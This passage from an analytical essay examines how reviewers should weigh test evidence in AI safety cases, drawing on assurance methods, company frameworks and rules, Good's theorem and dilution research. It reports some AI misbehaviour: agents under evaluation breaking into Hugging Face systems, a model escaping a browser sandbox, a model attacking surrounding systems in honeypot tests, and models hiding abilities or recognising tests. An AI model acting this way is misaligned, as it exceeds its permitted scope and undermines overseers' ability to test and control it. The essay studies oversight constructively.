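Assessors also search for defeaters. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence fails to support the claim, such as too little testing. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The developer must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. The case is complete when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

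### Whether the threshold is an admission test

Assessors apply the threshold after weighing the evidence, to make a yes-or-no decision about whether they may rely on a claim. In effect, they rule on whether the evidence is sufficient for one small claim at a time, not on whether it is admissible. Several weak results might meet the threshold together, which would answer Justice Stevens's objection in *Joiner*.

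The rules on provenance are closer to an admission test. Bloomfield and Rushby regard a result with no link to a claim as mere data, and they expect each result to come with information about the version and the test method. The security researcher's one-page report had no logs and did not name the version, so under these rules it could not support a claim.

Even a weak adverse result could enter the review as a rebutting defeater, because a challenge does not have to reach a minimum strength before anyone may raise it. Adverse results are therefore easier to introduce than reassuring ones. That fits a review in which the developer carries the burden of proof, though it also allows frivolous challenges. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers document defeaters poorly and inconsistently. It proposes 16 documentation criteria, including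 the version in which the problem appeared, how it was discovered and what assumptions the challenge rests on. These criteria would make a good form for outside researchers. If the form were compulsory, however, a researcher who couldn't tell which version of the model had answered might never have the challenge considered.

Methods also differ in what a successful defeater does to its target. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that qualitative defeaters either refute their target or leave it unchanged. In quantitative methods such as *Certus* (2025), a language for assessing confidence in safety cases, a defeater can lower confidence partially. A qualitative defeater may be enough for a reviewer who learns that the testers loaded the wrong model. If the testers loaded the right model but gave it only two attempts, the reviewer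 needs a way to reduce confidence in the result without rejecting it.

### Waymo's scores and the mapping study

*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method from the self-driving car company Waymo for judging how credible a safety case is. Assessors score each claim on procedural support, which depends on whether the company has specified a process, and on implementation support, which depends on whether it can demonstrate that it applied the process. An AI developer with a thorough written protocol for elicitation would score well on procedural support, but badly on implementation support if its testers had skipped half of the protocol.

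The assessors also score the status of each piece of evidence, independently of how well it supports any claim. This separates the two judgments more clearly than most safety cases do, but it grades evidence rather than excluding any. The method is mainly meant to help the company decide what to improve, so a poor score is a reason to do more work. Schnelle and colleagues present it as a starting point for assessing credibility and say it is not conclusive on its own.

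An outsider would often lack the information to grade an AI safety case in this way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) maps 112 studies of AI safety cases and structured safety arguments, collected by August 2025. Red-team results, stress tests and audits were common. But many of the safety cases did not specify whether the evidence was independent, recent or reproducible, or how much of the problem it covered. Some argued that a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing how well the baseline had been assured. Lee and colleagues do not count these failings, and they sometimes had to infer how a paper fitted their categories. Their study is a rough guide to the research literature and may not reflect what companies do internally.

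Lee and colleagues chose the studies with their own admission test. They scored 123 papers on eleven questions about relevance, method and clarity, dropped the 11 that averaged below 2 out of 5, and discussed borderline cases. They had to assess the quality of every paper to decide which to leave out, much as a judge applying Rule 403 has to estimate probative value.

### Putting numbers on confidence

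*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve methods for calculating how confident an assessor should be in a safety argument. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Six used theories of evidence that track uncertainty separately from belief, and one took a weighted average. The inventors had mostly defended their methods with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer.

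Graydon and Holloway of NASA reproduced the examples where they could, then varied the inputs. They stayed close to the original structures and rules so that nobody could accuse them of misusing a method. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods and concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

Several methods of combining confidence in subclaims can hide a serious weakness. If assessors are very confident in 19 subclaims and have almost no confidence in the twentieth, these methods still give high confidence overall, even if the twentieth concerns a hazard that could kill people. Results can also depend on how the author divides the argument. Averaging two subclaims at 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

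In a third example, a safety claim depended on having a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. The method therefore produced high confidence in safety even when the assessor was nearly certain that the list was wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that these methods assign confidence figures to arguments that should already have been rejected. In Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is sound and dealing with its defeaters. An assessor with almost no confidence in a subclaim could not judge it true, so the assessment would stop before the averaging. For the hazard list, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence in the list by the 90% confidence in the remaining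 subclaims. The result is 89.9% if the list is almost certainly complete and 76.5% if confidence in it is 85%. If confidence in the list were 0.01%, they would reject the argument.

This defence is in effect an argument for two steps, at least when someone plans to do arithmetic afterwards. It works well against extreme examples but is less convincing about the division of subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby call that example contrived and say that assessors would have less confidence in each part of a divided test campaign than in the whole. Careful assessors would, but a developer that lists five similar puzzle tests as separate evidence is making the same kind of division, and the formula gives a correct answer only if someone notices and lowers the inputs.

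Bloomfield and Rushby have also abandoned their earlier method as a general approach. It multiplied the confidence in all the subclaims, so twenty subclaims at 95% each would give only 36% confidence overall. Their new method uses different formulas depending on the kind of argument, for example whether the subclaims cover separate problems or the same problem in different ways. They answer the NASA critique with reasoning and recalculated examples, but Graydon and Holloway had asked for controlled experiments or historical studies.

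Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, found doubts among practitioners about whether quantitative methods give trustworthy results. They also describe a simple alternative that counts resolved defeaters, where 8|10 means that eight of ten are resolved. The count doesn't distinguish a trivial open doubt from a fatal one. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that verbal judgments can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the *Challenger* disaster, however, managers relied on numerical estimates over engineers' serious concerns about the seals.

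### Evidence from the whole life of a system

All of these methods assume that a safety case contains more than test results. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for relying on tests run just before release, and want evidence of decisions made throughout a system's life. Before training, managers might record the risks of a new architecture that hides more of a model's reasoning. During training, developers might change the data or later training stages to limit dangerous chemical and biological abilities. After release, developers would keep revising the safety case until they retired the model.

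Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They worry about "paper safety", where a document merely confirms a decision the developer has already made. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, likewise lists confirmation bias and assurance after the fact among the main weaknesses of current practice in safety engineering generally. For AI, Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of their studies linked claims to monitoring and governance during operation.

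Evidence from outside the tests can matter a great deal in aviation. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, a catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. If engineers know only that a system has been tested for some number of hours without a failure, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without one. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

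Engineers avoid this by having good reasons for confidence before they start the tests. If they are 95% confident that a system contains no critical faults, a failure-free test can support a prediction for a period about ten times as long as the test. They can also approve the first few aircraft for the first few months and add the experience from those flights to the evidence. With this approach, about 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate.

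AI developers have much less design knowledge to draw on. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to find reasons for trusting a machine learning system after it is built, because it lacks the kind of design that could supply them. This limits how far the criticism by Feakins and colleagues applies to AI. The designers of an aircraft engine can explain why it should survive a bird strike, but nobody designs a model to be unable to hack. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it, so records of careful development can't replace tests in an inability argument.

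But they can change how much weight a test result carries. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given only the first piece but expected if the claim were true. Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident that a model is incapable after it fails one set of puzzles. The reviewer gives it a 95% chance of failing a similar set, or 97% if it really is incapable. A second failure then raises confidence only to 51%. Records showing that the developer had removed hacking material from the training data could add more, because they would give a separate reason to expect the failures.

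A reviewer who looks only at test results would miss this support, as well as training records showing that the developer had taught the model to find software flaws and reports of misuse after release. An admission test for a safety case therefore has to allow such records and set suitable conditions for them. A minimum number of attempts makes sense for a hacking test but not for a monitoring log, where the reviewer would need to know what the system recorded and what it could have missed. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before reinforcement learning runs could produce some of the training records.

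## What company frameworks and public rules require of an evaluation

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. California requires the largest developers to publish one, and the EU's code of practice also calls for one. None of the frameworks and rules described below has reviewers decide whether a test result counts before deciding how much it counts. Most treat the quality of a test as one factor in a single overall judgement. Several also set a cautious default for when the evidence is too weak to settle the matter.

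### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in areas such as biology and hacking. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations, and serves as its published framework under California's law and its public summary under the EU code. When it was released on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

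That foundation is due to change. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from December 2023. OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version since. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers containment, monitoring and incident response but is not presented as a replacement. Version 2, from April 2025, is therefore probably still in force.

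The Governance Framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better scaffolds and techniques. This affects the weight of reassuring results much more than adverse ones, since a model that failed a task might succeed with a better scaffold, while a success already shows the ability. But OpenAI does not say how far above the measured score the true ability might be, so two reviewers could apply the same clause to the fictional developer's five puzzle tests and reach very different conclusions.

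Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests as proxies for dangerous capabilities and compares the scores with thresholds set in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability. If the score is high, OpenAI looks at further evidence, such as red-teaming by human experts or expensive tests by outside organisations, because the score alone does not prove that the model has the capability. Treating high and low scores differently makes sense for easy tests, since a model that can't solve short hacking puzzles is unlikely to be able to take over a company's network, while a model that can solve them might still fail to. But a low score rules out very little if the model was given too few tokens to attempt the test properly.

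OpenAI leaves such conflicts to a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how robust the test methods were. Robustness therefore affects a result's weight, but no clause on risk assessment excludes a result because its methods were poor. Score levels fixed in advance determine what follows from a score. They only slightly resemble an admission test, because a badly run test can also produce a score.

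The Governance Framework also requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In effect, the company has to list some possible defeaters in advance. For a claim that a model cannot hack, one such condition would be that a much better scaffold becomes available.

OpenAI expects little from tests before release for some risks. It thinks monitoring after release may address harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, better, and it says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. An admissibility test that covered only scaffolds and numbers of attempts would not help a reviewer with either risk.

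### Policies at other companies

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that the policies it compared called for evaluations meant to bring out a model's full capabilities. Developers typically planned to run these evaluations during training, before deployment, and after deployment.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 came closer to an admission test than OpenAI's documents do. It required testers to check that a result reflected the model's abilities rather than a fault in the test. They also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from the model, and to test versions without the safety training that might hide an ability. The check for faults reads like a condition for counting a result. The other requirements concern the strength of the whole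 argument, and if Anthropic could not make that argument, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 called for giving models the kind of scaffolding and other additions that people would probably use with them. It also set alert thresholds meant to warn the company before a model reached a dangerous level, which left some room for error in the tests. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these clauses are evidence of how developers approached the problem in 2025 but do not establish what either company requires now.

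*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. One criterion is whether the company justified its belief that its elicitation was thorough enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

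These percentages cover everything from risk identification to governance, so a low total does not show how well a framework handles elicitation. They are also grades for documents, and a company might test its models thoroughly but publish little about it, or promise excellent elicitation and then run out of time before a release.

### Public rules

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) contains the most detailed public requirements. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and it requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a result has to be right about the test setting, hold outside it, and come out the same when someone repeats the work.

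Testers must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and reduce the risk that a model deliberately hides its abilities. If the concern is misuse, their elicitation must match what realistic attackers could achieve. They must also match the model's expected use, for instance by giving it equivalent tools. Contamination falls under internal validity, because a score that comes from memorised answers does not accurately measure the model's skill even within the test.

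The Code imposes these requirements as duties on the developer, although a reviewer could turn them into an admission test with very little rewording. A developer whose elicitation fell short would have broken a commitment, but a reviewer would not therefore have to disregard the result. Under the Code, developers should allow for the remaining doubt by leaving a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and under-elicitation is listed as one of the uncertainties the margin should cover. This affects sufficiency, because the developer needs stronger evidence overall before it can accept the risk.

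California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and leaves testing standards almost entirely to developers. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, which include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also follow its own framework, and can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

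As a side effect, that last duty in SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their conditions vague. A company that promises ten attempts at every task breaks its framework if it makes only eight, but a promise to make a holistic judgement is very hard to break. Publication discourages vagueness to some extent because outsiders can criticise a vague framework, but a developer may well prefer criticism to a penalty.

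The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, may eventually add requirements for evaluations. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could cover the quality of test evidence, or only who signs off on a release. Auditors need criteria to check a company against, which could make a short list of conditions more attractive than it has been to companies working alone.

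The table classifies each requirement as a condition for counting a result, a factor in its weight, or neither. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from their 2025 policies.

| Document | Elicitation | Resemblance to deployment | Contamination | If a test falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Governance Framework | Result is a lower bound (weight) | Tests follow specific threat scenarios (weight) | No specific rule for risk assessment (neither) | Assume the threshold is crossed if OpenAI cannot rule it out (neither) |
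| Anthropic, May 2025 | Match a realistic attacker's resources (weight) | Test without safety training that may hide abilities (weight) | General check for faults in the test (close to a condition) | Act as though the threshold is crossed (neither) |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Add likely scaffolding (weight) | Same clause (weight) | No specific rule (neither) | Early alerts leave room for error (neither) |
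| EU Code | State of the art, matching attackers (duty that could become a condition) | Match expected use (same) | Part of internal validity (same) | Leave a safety margin (neither) |
| SB 53 | Developer decides (neither) | Developer decides (neither) | Developer decides (neither) | Developer must follow its own framework (neither) |

The documents give much more guidance on how to run a test than on what to do with a flawed one. They also don't specify who would decide whether a test is admissible. To apply any of these conditions, a reviewer would first need a proper account of the test, of the kind the STREAM reporting standard requires.

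### The "cannot rule out" rule

Most of the entries in the last column of the table are defaults. The best known is the "cannot rule out" rule. If a developer can't show that a model is below a dangerous threshold, it treats the model as above it. OpenAI has applied the rule even when it had no direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic used a similar rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction.

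OpenAI applied the rule to hacking in August 2026. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. Over a few days, internal tests of Astra, then unreleased, revealed large advances in coding and hacking. After consulting experts, the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

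OpenAI began taking precautions before it knew whether Astra was that capable. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. It also planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

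The rule allocates the burden of proof, so it applies after a reviewer has weighed the evidence. A reviewer could use it with either a one-step or a two-step review. It also makes poor tests much less useful to a developer, even if no one excludes them.

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% probability that a model is capable of an attack and will rule the capability out only below 1%. In the earlier example, a failure on a test of ten attempts had a likelihood ratio of 0.21. One failure would lower the probability to 17%, two independent failures to about 4%, and three to just under 1%. When the tester had cut the token budget, the ratio was 0.84, and the developer would need 27 independent failures to get below 1%. Tests as similar as the developer's five sets of puzzles are far from independent, so even 27 failures would probably be too few.

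OpenAI has not published a probability, such as 1%, below which it considers a capability ruled out, so "cannot rule out" can be read in very different ways. A strict reading would put every model above every threshold, because no test can bring the probability to zero, while a lenient one would let a developer rule out a capability after the model did poorly in a couple of runs. OpenAI must be using some standard between the two, but outsiders can't check whether it applies the same one to each model.

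The "cannot rule out" rule helps a reviewer handle the fictional security researcher's undocumented claim that the model took over a network. Under an ordinary burden of proof, the reviewer would have to decide whether the claim is believable enough to hold up a release. With this rule, the reviewer decides whether the developer's own evidence is strong enough to dismiss the possibility. The good test might be strong enough. The reviewer could also ask the developer to repeat that test on the kind of network the researcher described, which would probably settle the matter faster than arguing about the report.

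On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it can't have memorised from a published account. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

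The framework's risk assessment rules do not mention contamination, but OpenAI responded to it sensibly by keeping the suspect 100% score in its account and collecting better evidence alongside it. The score was useful as an early warning, although a reviewer could not have known from it alone how much of it came from memorized answers.

The August precaution turned out to be justified, but one case isn't enough to show that the rule is well calibrated. That would take a record of every time a company failed to rule out a capability, including the times when later tests found that the model lacked it. Such false alarms waste resources on unneeded precautions. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running of a trained model) that it monitors.

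The rule also covers only whether a model is dangerous, not whether its safeguards are adequate. Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was dangerous, its case for release depended on a belief that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because there are other safeguards, the remaining 8.5% would not necessarily all succeed. But OpenAI did not say it would assume that the safeguards were inadequate unless it could rule this out. If a reviewer is strict about claims of inability but lenient about claims of protection, the safety case still rests on weak evidence.

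The same applies to tests of the model's behaviour. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol took such an opportunity in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging if it would behave the same way outside a test. OpenAI's account does not include how often the model suspected that the opportunities were traps.

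### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI designed the tempting tasks after agents running one of its hacking evaluations broke into systems belonging to the AI model host Hugging Face. The agents were still being tested, so a framework focused on release decisions would have applied too late to prevent the break-ins. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The company had in effect relied on an unwritten inability argument that nobody had the chance to challenge.

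Guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 would require teams to write down such arguments in safety documentation for each frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI does not yet expect this documentation to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear safety cases, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out what the documentation should cover. The first area is alignment training, where the team has to find and repair faulty training tasks that would reward a model for cheating, and should also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. The second is containment, which includes repeated attempts by red teams to break out of the environment in which the model runs. The third is monitoring,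 which includes automatically suspending a training run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Once the team has finished the safety case, another staff member writes a dissent report. The dissenter looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

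A safety review usually lacks an opponent, and the dissent report partly provides one. A dissenter would probably notice that five tests used the same basic scaffold, or that they all involved an earlier version of the model. With access to internal records, the dissenter could also look for adverse results that the team left out, which an outside critic can't do.

The dissenter is still a colleague of the people whose work the report challenges, and depends on the same employer for pay and promotion. OpenAI's guidelines tie senior leaders' performance reviews to safety, which may help a little. The guidelines do not mention any similar protection for the dissenter. The report's value will depend heavily on who chooses its author and how much time the author gets.

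Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a run than a majority vote does. If three leaders each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time, but a majority would only half the time. The gain shrinks if they all read the same summary, because they are then likely to miss the same things. A veto also doesn't show which evidence was good enough to consider, unless the leader who uses it explains why.

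Two other provisions affect the quality of evidence more directly. The company should keep unalterable records of agents' actions in training, testing and internal use, and auditors should have enough access to verify the safety case. OpenAI wants the records mainly to investigate incidents, but they would also let a reviewer confirm which model the testers used and how many attempts it had. A reviewer could admit a result only if such records exist, although the guidelines do not require this.

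The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. As with the "cannot rule out" rule for possible capabilities, the company takes the precaution before anyone has established how bad the problem is. 卜 reports that OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice and expects to revise them.

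## Choosing between two steps and one

A reviewer of the fictional developer's safety case has to deal with six failed tests and the security researcher's report. The company frameworks and public rules don't specify whether to weigh all seven items or exclude some first. The theoretical case for weighing everything is very strong, but it assumes a better reviewer, and a developer with less stake in the outcome, than most safety reviews will have.

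### Good's theorem

In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before making a decision. Frank Ramsey had already worked out the argument in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version of it in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

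Suppose a reviewer has to choose an action A without knowing which state S the world is in, and U(A, S) measures how well each action turns out in each state. A reviewer who decides now picks the action with the highest expected value:

Value of deciding now = max over A of Σ P(S) U(A, S)

A reviewer who first looks at a result E can pick a different action for each possible result:

Value of looking first = Σ P(E) × [max over A of Σ P(S | E) U(A, S)]

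Whatever the result, the reviewer can still take the action that is best now. If they always did, seeing the result would make no difference on average, because the updated probabilities average out to the original ones. Choosing the best action after each result must therefore do at least as well on average, and it does better if some result would change the decision.

For example, suppose that releasing a model is worth 10 if it is incapable of an attack and -90 if it is capable, while holding it back is worth 0. The reviewer should then release the model only if the probability that it is capable is below 10%. The reviewer starts at 11%, and so would hold it back without further evidence. The developer then offers the test with the reduced token budget, which a capable model fails 80% of the time and an incapable one 95% of the time. If the model fails, the probability drops to 9.4%, just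 low enough to justify release. If it passes, the probability rises to 33%. Using the result is worth about 0.5 on average, which is small compared with 8.9 for a perfect test but more than the 0 the reviewer would get by excluding it.

Excluding a result is equivalent to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, whatever it shows. A one-step reviewer can assign whichever ratio the evidence justifies, whether that is 1 or 0.84.

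An admission cut-off loses information because it can exclude a result that is almost as informative as one it admits. Suppose the test requires ten attempts at each task. In the earlier example, a failure on all ten had a ratio of 0.21. With nine attempts, the ratio would be 0.24, yet the reviewer would ignore the result. Nobody could give a good reason for requiring ten attempts rather than nine. Several excluded results might also have been fairly strong evidence together, as Justice Stevens argued in *Joiner*.

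A two-step reviewer can avoid some of this by using yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the tester recorded the model version. The number of attempts would then affect only the result's weight.

### What the theorem leaves out

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the problem in the assumptions behind the proof. Some of these assumptions matter a good deal in a safety review. The proof assumes that the reasoner knows how probable each result would be in each state, updates correctly and uses no resources to look. It also assumes that looking does not affect the facts that determine how well each action turns out.

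A reviewer who gets the probabilities wrong can do worse with a test than without it. Suppose the reviewer in the example starts at 30%. A failure on the low-budget test should lower the probability only to 27%, so the reviewer would still hold the model back and the test would be useless. But a reviewer who mistakes it for the properly funded test, with a ratio of 0.21, will think the probability has dropped to 8% and release the model. The expected loss is about 15, far more than the 0.5 that the same test was worth in the favourable case.

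Selective reporting makes this mistake more likely. Suppose the developer ran puzzle tests until it had five failures and left out the successes. A capable model would eventually produce the same five failures, so the report should have a ratio close to 1. A reviewer who took the failures at face value and treated them as independent would multiply 0.84 by itself five times and get 0.42. Good's reasoner would avoid the error by asking how likely the developer was to *report* five failures. A real reviewer can't answer that without knowing how many tests the developer ran.

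The theorem also takes the evidence as given, but a developer can choose which tests to run once it knows how the reviewer will treat them. If weak tests each earn a little credit, running many of them may be cheaper than building one good test. If the reviewer instead sets a firm condition before testing starts, the developer knows that tests of an earlier version will earn no credit and has reason to spend the money elsewhere. This is close to Nance's argument that exclusion pushes litigants to bring better evidence. A one-step reviewer could announce steep discounts in advance, but a developer can dispute the size of a discount more easily than whether a log is missing.

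Firm conditions also create an incentive problem. A developer required to make ten attempts may stop at ten, even if the model was improving with each one. And the condition only works if the reviewer enforces it even when the developer's only tests fail to meet it and a release date is already set.

Finally, reading evidence takes time. A specialist might need days to work out that a test deserves a ratio of 0.84 rather than 0.21, but only minutes to check whether the report names the model version. Screening therefore saves time if the conditions are much easier to check than the weight is to estimate. If one condition were that elicitation had been "adequate", screening would save almost no time, because the reviewer would have to study every test closely to apply it.

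### Weak evidence and diluted judgements

Irrelevant facts can lead people to give relevant evidence too little weight, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley (1981) asked people to make predictions about others, such as a student's average grade. According to Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989), people made confident predictions when they knew only that a student studied 3 or 31 hours a week. When they also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants the student kept, they moved their predictions back towards the average, sometimes dramatically.

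Tetlock and Boettger ran a similar experiment with 160 undergraduates. Those who knew only the study hours predicted a grade 0.58 points away from the average of 3.0. Adding irrelevant facts like "plays tennis or racquetball about three or four times a month" reduced this difference to 0.32. Among students who expected to explain their judgement in an interview afterwards, the irrelevant facts reduced it from 0.62 to 0.11. These students had worked harder to find meaning in the facts. One decided that a cheerful student must be superficial, and so less likely to do well.

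A student who reads something into cheerfulness isn't provably wrong, but other experiments have a correct answer. In one by James Shanteau (1975), an experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes. Box A was 70% white and 30% red, and the other box was the reverse. After two white beads, the probability of box A is 84%. The next two pairs each had one white and one red bead, which cancel out, so the probability should have stayed at 84%. People's average estimate started at 69% and fell to 64% and then 61%. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* suggests that people take a simple average of strong and weak evidence when they should add it up.

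If a safety reviewer averaged the test results, the five puzzle tests would weaken the developer's one good test, and the developer would be better off leaving them out. More worryingly, a developer with one strong adverse result could add weak reassuring ones, and a reviewer who averaged them all would worry less than the strong result justified.

The effect is not reliable, though. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered repeat of the grade task with 796 people, which found no dilution. In Peters and Rothbart's *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, the outcome depended on how well the irrelevant facts fitted people's picture of, say, a hard-working student.

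Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, found that when weak arguments pointed the same way as a strong one, people sometimes added the arguments' strengths and sometimes averaged them. Adding three weak arguments to a strong one for renovating a cultural centre raised support from 3.88 to 4.22 on a five-point scale. In a second experiment, about a railway line, adding weak arguments lowered support from 3.75 to 3.47. Obermaier and Koch suspect that people averaged only when the gap between strong and weak was large. A reviewer therefore can't assume that several weak tests will distort judgement in a particular direction. If people add, they may give five similar puzzle tests too much credit.

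Kemmelmeier (2004, *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*) tested possible remedies for dilution in three experiments with 259 people. Telling people to distinguish useful facts from useless ones did not reduce dilution. Dilution disappeared only when they removed the useless facts before making a judgement. This fairly directly supports a separate first step, at least for results that are close to worthless. It also suggests a limit to the German practice of written reasons. A reviewer who expects to justify every weight may, like the students awaiting an interview, find significance in tests that have none, unless someone has already removed those tests.

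### Whether people can ignore what they exclude

Irrelevant facts may be fairly easy to discard, but persuasive evidence is harder. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave 265 judges at five conferences questionnaires that asked them to decide several imaginary cases. For each case, some judges saw only the proper evidence, while others also saw information they were supposed to ignore. In most of the cases, the judges ruled on the disputed information themselves, and the right-hand column below covers only those who ruled against using it.

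| Information to ignore | Decisions without it | Decisions by judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Injured plaintiff's offer to settle for $175,000 | Average award of $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Injured plaintiff's demand for $10 million | Average award of $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private admission to his lawyer | 56% found for the plaintiff | 29% |
| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | 49% convicted | 20% |
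| Injured plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average award of $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts prosecutors had promised not to use | Sentence of 78 months | Average of 86 months |
| Drugs and a gun found in a police search | 24% found grounds for the search | 28% |
| Confession obtained after police refused a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% |

Excluding the private admission made hardly any difference. The judges who excluded it found for the plaintiff 29% of the time, compared with 25% for those who allowed it, though only twelve judges allowed it. The effect of the old convictions was weaker and only marginally significant.

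In the last two cases the judges did ignore the information, or came close. Wistrich and colleagues do not know why. Judges may use rules of thumb for police searches, or they may take more care over rulings that a higher court is likely to review. The samples were also too small to rule out modest effects. If seeing the drugs and the gun had shifted decisions by 20 percentage points, the experiment would have had only a 57% chance of detecting it.

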